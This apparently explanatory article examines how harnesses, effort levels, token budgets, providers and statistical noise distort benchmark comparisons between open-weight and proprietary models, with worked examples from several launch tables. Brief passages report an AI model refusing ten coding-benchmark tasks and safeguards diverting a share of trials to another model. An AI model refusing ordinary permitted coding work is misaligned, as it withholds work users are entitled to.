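| Standard error of the gap | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
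| Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models | About 3% | About 16% |

If a is the number of questions only C got right and b the number only D got right, the standard error is:

√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

The last row of the table treats each question on which the models differ as a coin toss. Eighteen tosses rarely split 14 to 4, but 42 tosses split 26 to 16 fairly often. Both columns have the same totals, 180 and 170, so someone who sees only the totals can't tell which column applies.

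If each model answers every question several times, the evaluator averages each model's results on each question, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error of those differences across questions. This requires results for each question, which most launch tables leave out. Terminal-Bench keeps the data from its leaderboard runs on a public site, so other people can do the calculation.

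Pairing also reduces the number of questions a test needs. If two models score near 90% and differ on 10% of the questions, measuring the gap between them with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,000 questions. Testing them on separate sets of questions would take about 1,800 questions per model.

### When a setting helps one model more

A setting that adds five points to both models leaves the gap between them unchanged. It biases the comparison only if it helps one model more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction:

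interaction = (gain of model A from the setting) − (gain of model B from the setting)

Working out whether a gap between two models survives a change of setting takes four scores, two for each model, with and without the setting. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier set of 89 tasks, includes four such scores. Terminus 2 is Terminal-Bench's own harness.

| | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Gain from developer's harness |
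|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 0.3 | −2.2 | 2.5 |

Each model did better in its own developer's harness, and GPT-5.5 gained more, so the order changes. But each of the four scores has a margin of about 2 points, which gives the interaction a margin of more than 4, so the 2.5 points could be chance. An interaction combines the noise of four scores, while a gap combines the noise of only two, so measuring an interaction as precisely as a gap takes about twice as many runs of each configuration.

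R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) describes a similar reversal in the developers' own figures. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored about 83% when Anthropic ran it in mini-SWE-agent too. OpenAI's model leads by 3.7 points when each company's score for its own model is used, and trails by about 1 point when both scores come from Anthropic. Neither gap measures Fable 5 alone, because its safeguards passed 20.9% of the trials to Claude Opus 4.8.

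A limit that is the same for every model can still produce an interaction. Terminal-Bench ran version 4.0 without turning on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens. That probably made little difference to most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5 and sometimes ran out of room, so the setting might have helped it, according to Terminal-Bench.

The largest apparent interaction between model and test settings involves an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek reported 90.6% for it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models independently, measured 74.5% over three full trials. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists 85.8%, which is much closer to DeepSeek's figure for that model.

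| Source of both scores | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.6% | 88.8% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 1.8 points |
| Vals AI | 74.5% | 85.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, by 11.2 points |

The open-weight model scores 16 points lower in Vals AI's table than in DeepSeek's, while the proprietary one scores 3 points lower. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop as large as 16 points, and a bad provider probably can't either, since Vals AI used DeepSeek's own service. Vals AI ran the model at high effort, one level below DeepSeek's max. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, reducing the effort value to 25 lowered the model's score by only 8.2 points, and the worst of the eight harness configurations lowered it by 6.5. If those two losses simply added up, the score would still be 75.9%, a drop of 14.7 points rather than 16.

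Some other difference must therefore have contributed, or a harness outside DeepSeek's list must suit the model badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Vals AI's leaderboard comes from Terminus 2, which DeepSeek didn't try. Time limits and machine size could also have contributed. To find the cause, one evaluator would need to run both models both ways, changing one setting at a time. Until someone does that, DeepSeek's 1.8-point lead on this test shouldn't be given much weight.

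### DeepSWE and a lead of 0.2 points

DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks written from scratch for the benchmark. DeepSeek gives these scores:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (proprietary) | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 73.0% |

DeepSeek describes its model as "surpassing leading proprietary models" on this test, but its lead over Opus 5 is 0.2 points, less than a quarter of one task. A single run of 113 tasks at this level has a standard error of about 4 points. Repeating the runs and pairing the results by task would reduce that error, but not to anywhere near 0.2 points, so the three models are statistically tied even before differences in settings are considered.

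DeepSeek labels the two proprietary scores "Max" but doesn't name the harness or say where the scores came from. They may come from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. Epoch AI, which republishes that leaderboard, says every current entry uses mini-SWE-agent at a stated effort level and runs the full set of tasks four times. Timeouts count as failures, but provider faults don't. DeepSeek also used mini-SWE-agent for its own model, so if the rivals' scores are from the leaderboard, the comparison follows the same-settings rule fairly well.

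DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses its lead over Opus 5 when its harness changes. If Opus 5 stays at 74.0%, DeepSeek's model trails it by 1.4 points in DeepSeek's own Minimal mode, by 4.2 in Claude Code and by 8.5 in OpenCode. It leads in only one of the eight configurations, mini-SWE. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranges from 1.2 points ahead to 7.5 behind, and again leads only in mini-SWE.

But this range doesn't estimate how much the gap varies, because Opus 5's score would probably change too. If OpenCode lowered Opus 5's score by 8.7 points, as it did DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the lead would still be 0.2. DeepSeek's eight scores show how much the harness affects one model, but estimating the interaction between model and harness also requires scores for Opus 5.

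DeepSeek's model would keep its lead outside mini-SWE only if the missing scores were rather surprising. In Claude Code, for example, Opus 5 would have to lose more than 4.2 points in a harness built by its own developer, and it could easily gain instead. For a developer who is free to choose the harness, the DeepSWE score isn't a good reason to pick DeepSeek's model over Opus 5, though a tie at a much lower price might be.

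### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a gap of 20 points

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek reports 31.2% for its model and 51.8% for Opus 5. The standard error of this 20.6-point gap is about 8 points by a cautious calculation that treats each score as a single run and ignores pairing. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

DeepSeek again labels the rivals "Max" without naming a harness. Its figures don't match those on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which does name the settings:

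| Model | DeepSeek's figure | Leaderboard's figure | Leaderboard's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (proprietary) | 51.8% | 53.9% | Xhigh effort, Claude Code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 39.9% | 37.3% | Max effort, Codex |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 37.9% | 41.8% | Max effort, Claude Code |

The two sets differ by 2 to 4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down, which is about what repeated runs might produce. Opus 5 leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by more than 20 points whichever set is used.

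That is far more than the 8.7 points by which a change of harness moved this model's score in DeepSeek's tests, and more than the 16 points between DeepSeek's figure and Vals AI's. Those differences are also mostly drops from a good starting score. DeepSeek ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 at maximum effort in Minimal mode, the best of the eight configurations on version 2.1, so other settings would probably raise the score by less than those amounts.

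These comparisons come from other tests, and harnesses can matter more on hard tasks, as the 28-point swing on GAIA showed. Still, DeepSeek, which has the most reason to find a better setup, acknowledges a gap to much larger models on science-oriented agent tasks that need expert knowledge. Opus 5's lead on this benchmark therefore very likely reflects a difference between the models.

GPT-5.6 Sol leads DeepSeek's model by 8.7 points on DeepSeek's figures and by 6.1 on the leaderboard's. Either lead is small enough to be due to the harness or chance.

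DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored above Opus 5 on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, 90.6% to 89.1%, but far below it on version 4.0. The leading models score so close to the maximum on version 2.1 that there is little room for a gap. The choice of tasks shifted the gap between the two models by 22 points, more than the choice of harness did in any of DeepSeek's tests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

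Gaps in points are hard to compare across benchmarks, so evaluators often convert them into time. They find the earliest proprietary model that did as well as a given open-weight model and count the days between the two releases. The results for 2026 range from about two to seven months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one scale. Epoch AI has a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cybersecurity. CAISI and AISI each compared GLM-5.2 with earlier proprietary models. The Decoder reports the lag that Lyptus Research found in its study of time horizons.

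| Source | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in several subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
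| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyber exercises | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Leading models | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

The settings behind these figures differ. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million for each of its ten runs of the long exercise. It used outside providers for the open-weight models. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself and used Z.ai's recommended settings. Raschka worked from published index scores and doesn't state the effort levels or harnesses.

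Some of the spread comes from the date on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1, the proprietary model it had matched, had changed. Any estimate of this type grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. AISI's figures measure the lag at release, so the closest figures in Raschka's data are 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 95 for the earlier Kimi K3.

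More of the difference comes from comparing different models. On the same index and the same day, Raschka put Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. AISI's 4-month figure describes a model from June. In April, AISI had seen two of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. If open-weight models still hadn't done so by October, we would expect the longer lag that Epoch AI found that month.

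The choice of tasks matters even for one model and one evaluator. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on its overall measure and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long tasks. AISI considers the long tasks weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

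An overall figure can hide large differences of this kind. CAISI's is based on a statistical model from educational testing in which each AI model i has one ability, θᵢ, and each task j has one difficulty, δⱼ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In an earlier evaluation, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, both at max effort. The 199-point gap means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of success, so it should solve 76% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on one set of maths problems, 97% to 92%, and much lower on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, 44% to 60%. The formula can't represent this difference because it gives each model one ability score for all kinds of task,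 which implies that Opus 4.6 is ahead on all of them.

The same pattern appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. It was 1.3 points ahead of GPT-5 on one maths test, 6.8 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 33.5 points behind on Cybench, a cyber test. A lag in months averages over gaps like these, so a buyer with a particular job in mind should look instead at the benchmark closest to that job.

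### How much of the lag elicitation could explain

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it didn't look for the elicitation methods or optimisations that would suit those models. CAISI's results give some reason to accept "slightly". CAISI set up GLM-5.2 more carefully and, like AISI, found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tasks, servers and settings, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

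The agreement is only approximate, though, because lags change in jumps. An improvement in GLM-5.2's score changes the estimate only if the new score reaches that of the next proprietary model. Near such a threshold, a small drop in score can change the lag a lot. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Amazon Ergo scored 323. If losing an effort setting had lowered Kimi's score by 14 points, its lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93.

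Differences in token budgets could distort the gap more. According to Lyptus Research, the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models also lag the best proprietary ones by 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. But raising the token limit from 2 million to 10 million multiplied GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon by 3.4, equal to ten months of progress at that rate. Even if second tries account for part of the increase, giving only the proprietary models the larger budget could more than double the apparent lag.

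Elicitation is a less convincing explanation for the dispute about GLM-5.2's coding. Z.ai, its developer, placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". Since Opus 4.8 came out less than three weeks before GLM-5.2, that would make the lag on coding very short. Three tests with a shared harness within each put GLM-5.2 well behind:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
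|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (CAISI) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSWE (public leaderboard) | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| PortBench (CAISI) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 is also about 18 points behind the older Opus 4.6. A harness that suited it better might narrow that gap, and Z.ai's condition about token use amounts to a same-budget rule, which could favour a model that writes less. But CAISI had already tested the model with Z.ai's own settings and maximum thinking. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the gap than the settings do. GLM-5.2 is less than 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems have been public for years, and furthest behind on a test that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it.

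More generally, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks often rely on outside providers, whose faults make the gap look larger. An evaluator can avoid both errors by using private tasks and running the open-weight model on a server where it has already matched its developer's scores.

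The picture is more hopeful for open-weight models when the gap is measured by how long they take to catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and timed how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each. The time halved from one era to the next. They ran each open model with the serving software and hardware of its release period and the sampling settings from its model card, so bugs from the first weeks after a release would count against it. But by the time open models catch up with the first model of an era, the leading model has usually improved, so the catch-up time can halve while the distance to the leader stays the same.

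## Reporting the settings and checking a published comparison

Readers can't judge whether a gap between models would remain under other settings unless the evaluator reports the settings used. Careful evaluators report many of them, but each leaves out different ones.

### What evaluators disclose

The table sets CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and AISI's cyber comparison of open-weight and closed models beside three other disclosures. These are Epoch AI's methodology page; Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how the company builds its index of model ability; and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model card, which is the page of facts that a developer publishes with a model's weights.

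| Setting | CAISI | AISI | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | Maximum for GLM-5.2, missing for proprietary models | Missing | Missing | In the model's label | In the column heading |
| Budget | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | 2.5 million or 100 million tokens | Missing | The developer's output limit, plus turn limits for agents | Missing for most tests |
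| Harness | ReAct | Missing | Inspect, with public task code | Its own, Stirrup, for long office projects | Differs by test and model |
| Prompt | Full text for maths | Missing | Asks for step-by-step work, with an empty system prompt | Full text | Missing for most tests |
| Provider and number format | Own servers and FP8 for GLM-5.2 | Outside providers, format missing | Missing | Each model's API provider | 4-bit weights, provider missing |
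| Runs | Missing, but standard errors present | 5 attempts per short task, 10 long runs | Usually 16 on GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5, depending on the test | 3 for most vision tests, missing for most others |
| Cost | Missing | Per long run and per solved task | Missing | Cost of running the index | Missing |
| Rivals' scores | Own tests | Own tests | Own tests, with links for outside results | Own tests | Own tests, leaderboards and rivals' reports |

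CAISI gives the fullest account of how it ran GLM-5.2, but its appendix doesn't list the effort level it used for the proprietary models. If those models ran below their maximum effort while GLM-5.2 ran at its maximum, CAISI's figures understate the proprietary models' lead.

Epoch AI's omissions matter less than they appear to in the table, because it publishes logs of most of its runs, where readers can look up every prompt, answer and token count. It uses Chat Completions for OpenAI's models, which had no standard way to send reasoning back to the model. This is harmless for tests with one question and one reply, but it could lower an agent's score.

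Artificial Analysis says that it tests all models under identical conditions, with some exceptions that affect thinking. A model with thinking on runs at temperature 0.6, unless its developer recommends another value, and gets the largest output limit the developer allows. A model with thinking off runs at temperature 0 with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The difference between a model's two entries therefore comes from the thinking mode, the temperature and the output limit together.

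ARC Prize publishes a separate score and cost for each effort level and harness, but runs each configuration only once. Among proprietary developers, xAI labelled effort levels in its August 2026 launch table but took rivals' scores from published results.

### Developers' scores and independent ones

Epoch AI checked whether developers inflate their own results, using GPQA Diamond scores for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer.

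| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had used voting to raise their scores.

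The significance test was lenient, flagging only differences larger than about 4 to 6 points, because Epoch AI's standard errors include the chance variation from which questions were selected, even though both sides used the same 198 questions. The average difference of only 0.7 points is more informative, and it means these developers as a group can't have been exaggerating much.

There are exceptions even on this test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the settings, but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature.

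More recent scores agree well. The Kimi K3 card gives 91.2% for GLM-5.2, and CAISI measured 91.4%. The corresponding scores are 91.0% and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 93.5% and 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

This agreement doesn't carry over to agent tests, because a developer running GPQA Diamond has few settings to choose. The model reads a question and picks one of four answers, without tools or a harness. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from recent Japanese financial certification exams, gave models tools and ran them in several harnesses, three times each.

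| Harness | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 91.9 | 92.9 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 1.0 |
| Terminus-2 | 96.4 | 92.1 | Claude Fable 5, by 4.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 96.3 | 84.9 | Claude Fable 5, by 11.4 |

Moonshot AI could truthfully publish the first row and Anthropic the last. A developer's own harness doesn't always give its model the higher score. The older Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9 in Moonshot AI's Kimi Code and 74.7 in mini-SWE-agent. If an independent evaluator gets a very different agent score from the developer's, as Vals AI did with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the evaluator may simply have used a different harness.

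### Whether developers report the same tests

Comparing two launch announcements also requires a test that appears in both. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most common, AIME 2025, was in 46.8% of releases, and the fifteenth most common was in 16.0%.

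Open-weight and proprietary developers also favoured different tests. The coding test LiveCodeBench ranked first among open-weight releases and fourteenth among proprietary ones. GPQA Diamond ranked first among proprietary releases and fourth among open-weight ones, so it is one of the few tests likely to appear in both announcements. Leading models now score within a few points of each other on it.

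Baack and colleagues conclude that the announcements allow very limited comparison between models. That is true for a reader comparing two separate announcements. But many launch tables include rivals' scores, so a test that only one developer uses can still compare models within that developer's table. The reader then has to trust that the developer chose the test fairly and tested the rival models properly.

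The study may overstate how comparable the announcements are, because it generally counted different ways of scoring a test as one benchmark. On ProgramBench, for example, Moonshot AI's table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 77.6 and DeepSeek's gives it 23.0, both at max effort. The scores probably differ because DeepSeek counts only programs that pass at least 95% of the hidden tests, while the higher figure is an average that includes partly working programs.

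### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has drafted voluntary guidance on such tests, called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from scholars at Princeton, urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

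*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a more detailed document, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It builds on AI 800-2 and still links to that document's initial draft. It advises evaluators to choose a reasoning effort that suits the purpose of the test and to report it with the results. It also advises them to record the provider, any known details of how the provider serves the model, the state of the safeguards, the number of trials, and the settings they tried and rejected.

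NAAIMES recommends always grading every model the same way. It recommends matching prompts and other settings for some purposes, but not when the evaluator wants to know what each model can do at its best. By this standard, turning thinking on for both models needs a reason tied to the question the evaluator is trying to answer.

Some of NAAIMES's advice is hard to follow on small tests. It suggests tuning the settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and using the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions, and a model that gets 90% right would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, instead of 2 on the full test. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb. If a test is small, evaluators would do better to tune on a different one. NAAIMES also leaves most problems specific to agent tests, including harness design, to other guides.

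In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Elicitation affects all three. If an effort setting never reaches the model, the test lacks internal validity because it doesn't measure what it was meant to. If the token limit is far below what real users have, the result may not hold outside the test, so it may lack external validity. Other evaluators also need to know the settings to reproduce a score.

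### What to publish with a score

The following list would let a reader check most comparisons. It applies to each score, because one table column can mix several setups.

- The exact model version and the dates of the test
- The effort level, the average number of output tokens including thinking, and the share of responses with any thinking
- The limit on each attempt, its unit, and the share of attempts that reached it
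- The harness and its version, the tools, and whether the model gets its earlier reasoning back
- The prompt, temperature and other sampling settings
- The provider and, for an open-weight model, the number format
- Whether safeguards were on, and how many tasks ended in a refusal or went to another model
- The number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and the margin of error
- The total cost
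- Who ran the test, and which other settings they tried

### Checking a published chart

A reader with a finished chart can work through these checks in order:

1. Write down the claim and the matching rule it needs. "Better value" needs equal budgets, and "more capable" needs best effort for each model.
2. Find out who produced each score. Scores from one evaluator are the easiest to compare.
3. Check that the label at the top of each column holds for the row in question, including the effort level and any fallback.
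4. Compare the harness, tools and limits for the two models in that row.
5. Make sure that both scores use the same version of the test, the same metric and the same number of attempts.
6. Compare the gap with the margin of error, and with how far a change of settings has moved similar scores.
7. Look for an outside evaluator who tested both models, and for earlier versions of the chart.

The third check can change the meaning of a claim. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at max effort and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort in one table. The largest of the open models beats Terra on one agent test. The paper's text rightly mentions Terra's effort level, since Terra might have won at max effort.

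### Kimi K3's table, line by line

In Moonshot AI's six-column table, the headings for Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 have the label "max", and the heading for GPT-5.5 has "xhigh". Fable 5's heading also has a note that it ran with fallback. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report of July 27, concludes that Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance but consistently outperforms the other models. These are claims about capability, so the suitable rule is best effort for each model.

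The nine coding tests show how much can vary within two columns.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness for Kimi K3 | Harness for Sol | Who tested Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 73.0 | Kimi Code | mini-SWE-agent | Public leaderboard |
| ProgramBench | 77.8 | 77.6 | Kimi Code | Not named | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 | Kimi Code | Codex | OpenAI |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 56.1 | Not named | Not named | Artificial Analysis |
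| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 71.3 | Kimi Code | Codex | Moonshot AI |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 39.0 | Claude Code | Codex | Moonshot AI |
| PostTrainBench | 36.6 | 34.6 | Claude Code | Codex | Moonshot AI |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 48.3 | 46.2 | Kimi Code | Codex | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 64.8 | Kimi Code | Codex | Moonshot AI |

Kimi K3 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the nine tests. It leads by an average of 5.0 points on the five tests where Moonshot AI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but trails by an average of 0.8 points on the four where someone else did.

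The other proprietary models don't show this pattern, so there is no general sign that Moonshot AI held its rivals back. On other people's runs, Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 by 1.6 points and leads Opus 4.8 by 6.7. On Moonshot AI's runs, it trails Fable 5 by 0.9 and leads Opus 4.8 by only 2.9. The two groups of runs also use different tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ten refusals on Kimi Code Bench may explain much of its gap with Kimi K3. Still, someone choosing between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol should look for an independent run of FrontierSWE before relying on a ten-point lead.

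Moonshot AI's choice of harness for its own model, Kimi K3, seems to have made little difference on the two tests where the company gives a second score. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent and 73.7 on Kimi Code Bench in Claude Code. But its score on *JFinBench* varied by 4.9 points between harnesses, so a reader can't assume that the choice made little difference on the other seven tests.

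The footnotes change how several lines of the table should be read, as does comparing the table with an earlier version in Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

| Line | Detail | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All six models are within 3.1 points, and one run has a standard error of nearly 2 | There is no clear order |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 had 84.6 at launch and has 88.0 on the card | Kimi K3's lead over it fell from 3.7 points to 0.3 |
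| SWE-Marathon | Moonshot AI adapted some tasks to other processors, took GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai and names no source for GPT-5.5's | Kimi K3's leads over GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are unreliable |
| PostTrainBench | Kimi K3 ran on H20 processors, while the official setting behind Opus 4.8's score uses H100s | The 2.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 may partly reflect the hardware |
| BrowseComp | Kimi K3 gets 91.2 with compaction and 90.4 without | The lower score equals GPT-5.6 Sol's |
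| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 ran at xhigh, with 40% of tasks downgraded | The column heading, "max", is wrong for this line |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Kimi K3's score rose from 73.2 to 76.5, while its rivals' stayed the same | Kimi K3 moved from fifth to second, and no footnote explains why |

The stated sampling settings changed too. The announcement gives a top-p of 1.0 for every test, but the card gives 0.95 for single-step tests such as GPQA Diamond. (A lower top-p stops the model from picking more of the least likely tokens.) Since Kimi K3's GPQA score is 93.5 in both, Moonshot AI probably corrected the description without rerunning the test.

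Sources are also missing for some reasoning scores. The footnotes, which a copy of the card on Hugging Face preserves in full, list Artificial Analysis as the source for the science test CritPt and the long-document test AA-LCR, but give no source for the rivals' scores on GPQA Diamond. The table doesn't include token use, cost or margins of error, so it can't support a claim about efficiency.

The seventh check resolves much of the uncertainty. On ten lines, either Artificial Analysis or Vals AI produced the scores for all six models:

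| Rival | Lines on which Kimi K3 scores higher |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | 3 of 10 |

Some of these leads are less than a point, and Moonshot AI chose which outside tests to include. Even so, the ten lines support its claim about the three weaker rivals and its admission about Fable 5. They also put Kimi K3 about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, a better result for Kimi K3 than the technical report claims.

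Details like these are easily lost when someone else republishes the scores. NVIDIA (2026) repeats Kimi K3's results on ten benchmarks in its own card and labels them "partner-reported". It shortens the coding notes to one sentence that lists the harnesses, so a reader cannot tell which harness produced which score.

### Objections to full disclosure

The most practical reason evaluators publish less is cost. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, running seven benchmarks cost $2,767 for o1 and $109 for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the cost of running Artificial Analysis' index on Kimi K3 at $2,437. Testing all three of Kimi K3's effort levels would cost about $7,300 if each cost the same.

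This is a good reason not to demand every combination of settings, but it doesn't justify leaving out the ones used, since an evaluator already knows the effort level, harness and provider and can report them with almost no work. If money is short, running a sample of the tasks at a second effort level is more useful than testing only one level.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding some details. A proprietary developer may fear that publishing its model's raw reasoning would help rivals copy the model, or may not want to publish the prompts in its harness. But readers don't need the raw reasoning to judge a comparison. The number of thinking tokens is enough for most purposes, and customers can usually work it out from their bills. If a harness has to stay secret, the developer can also report a score from a public one, as Moonshot AI did for DeepSWE.

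Test security conflicts more directly with openness, because published questions and answers can end up in training data. Evaluators can protect the questions and still publish the settings. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on 657 private tasks but discloses the 50-turn limit and the scoring rules. Epoch AI puts its logs behind a check that blocks bots, and for its hardest maths test, FrontierMath, it shows model outputs on only ten public problems. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. It will begin with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

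Outsiders still cannot check private tests for faulty questions or grading errors. A second evaluator with confidential access could look for both without making the tests public.
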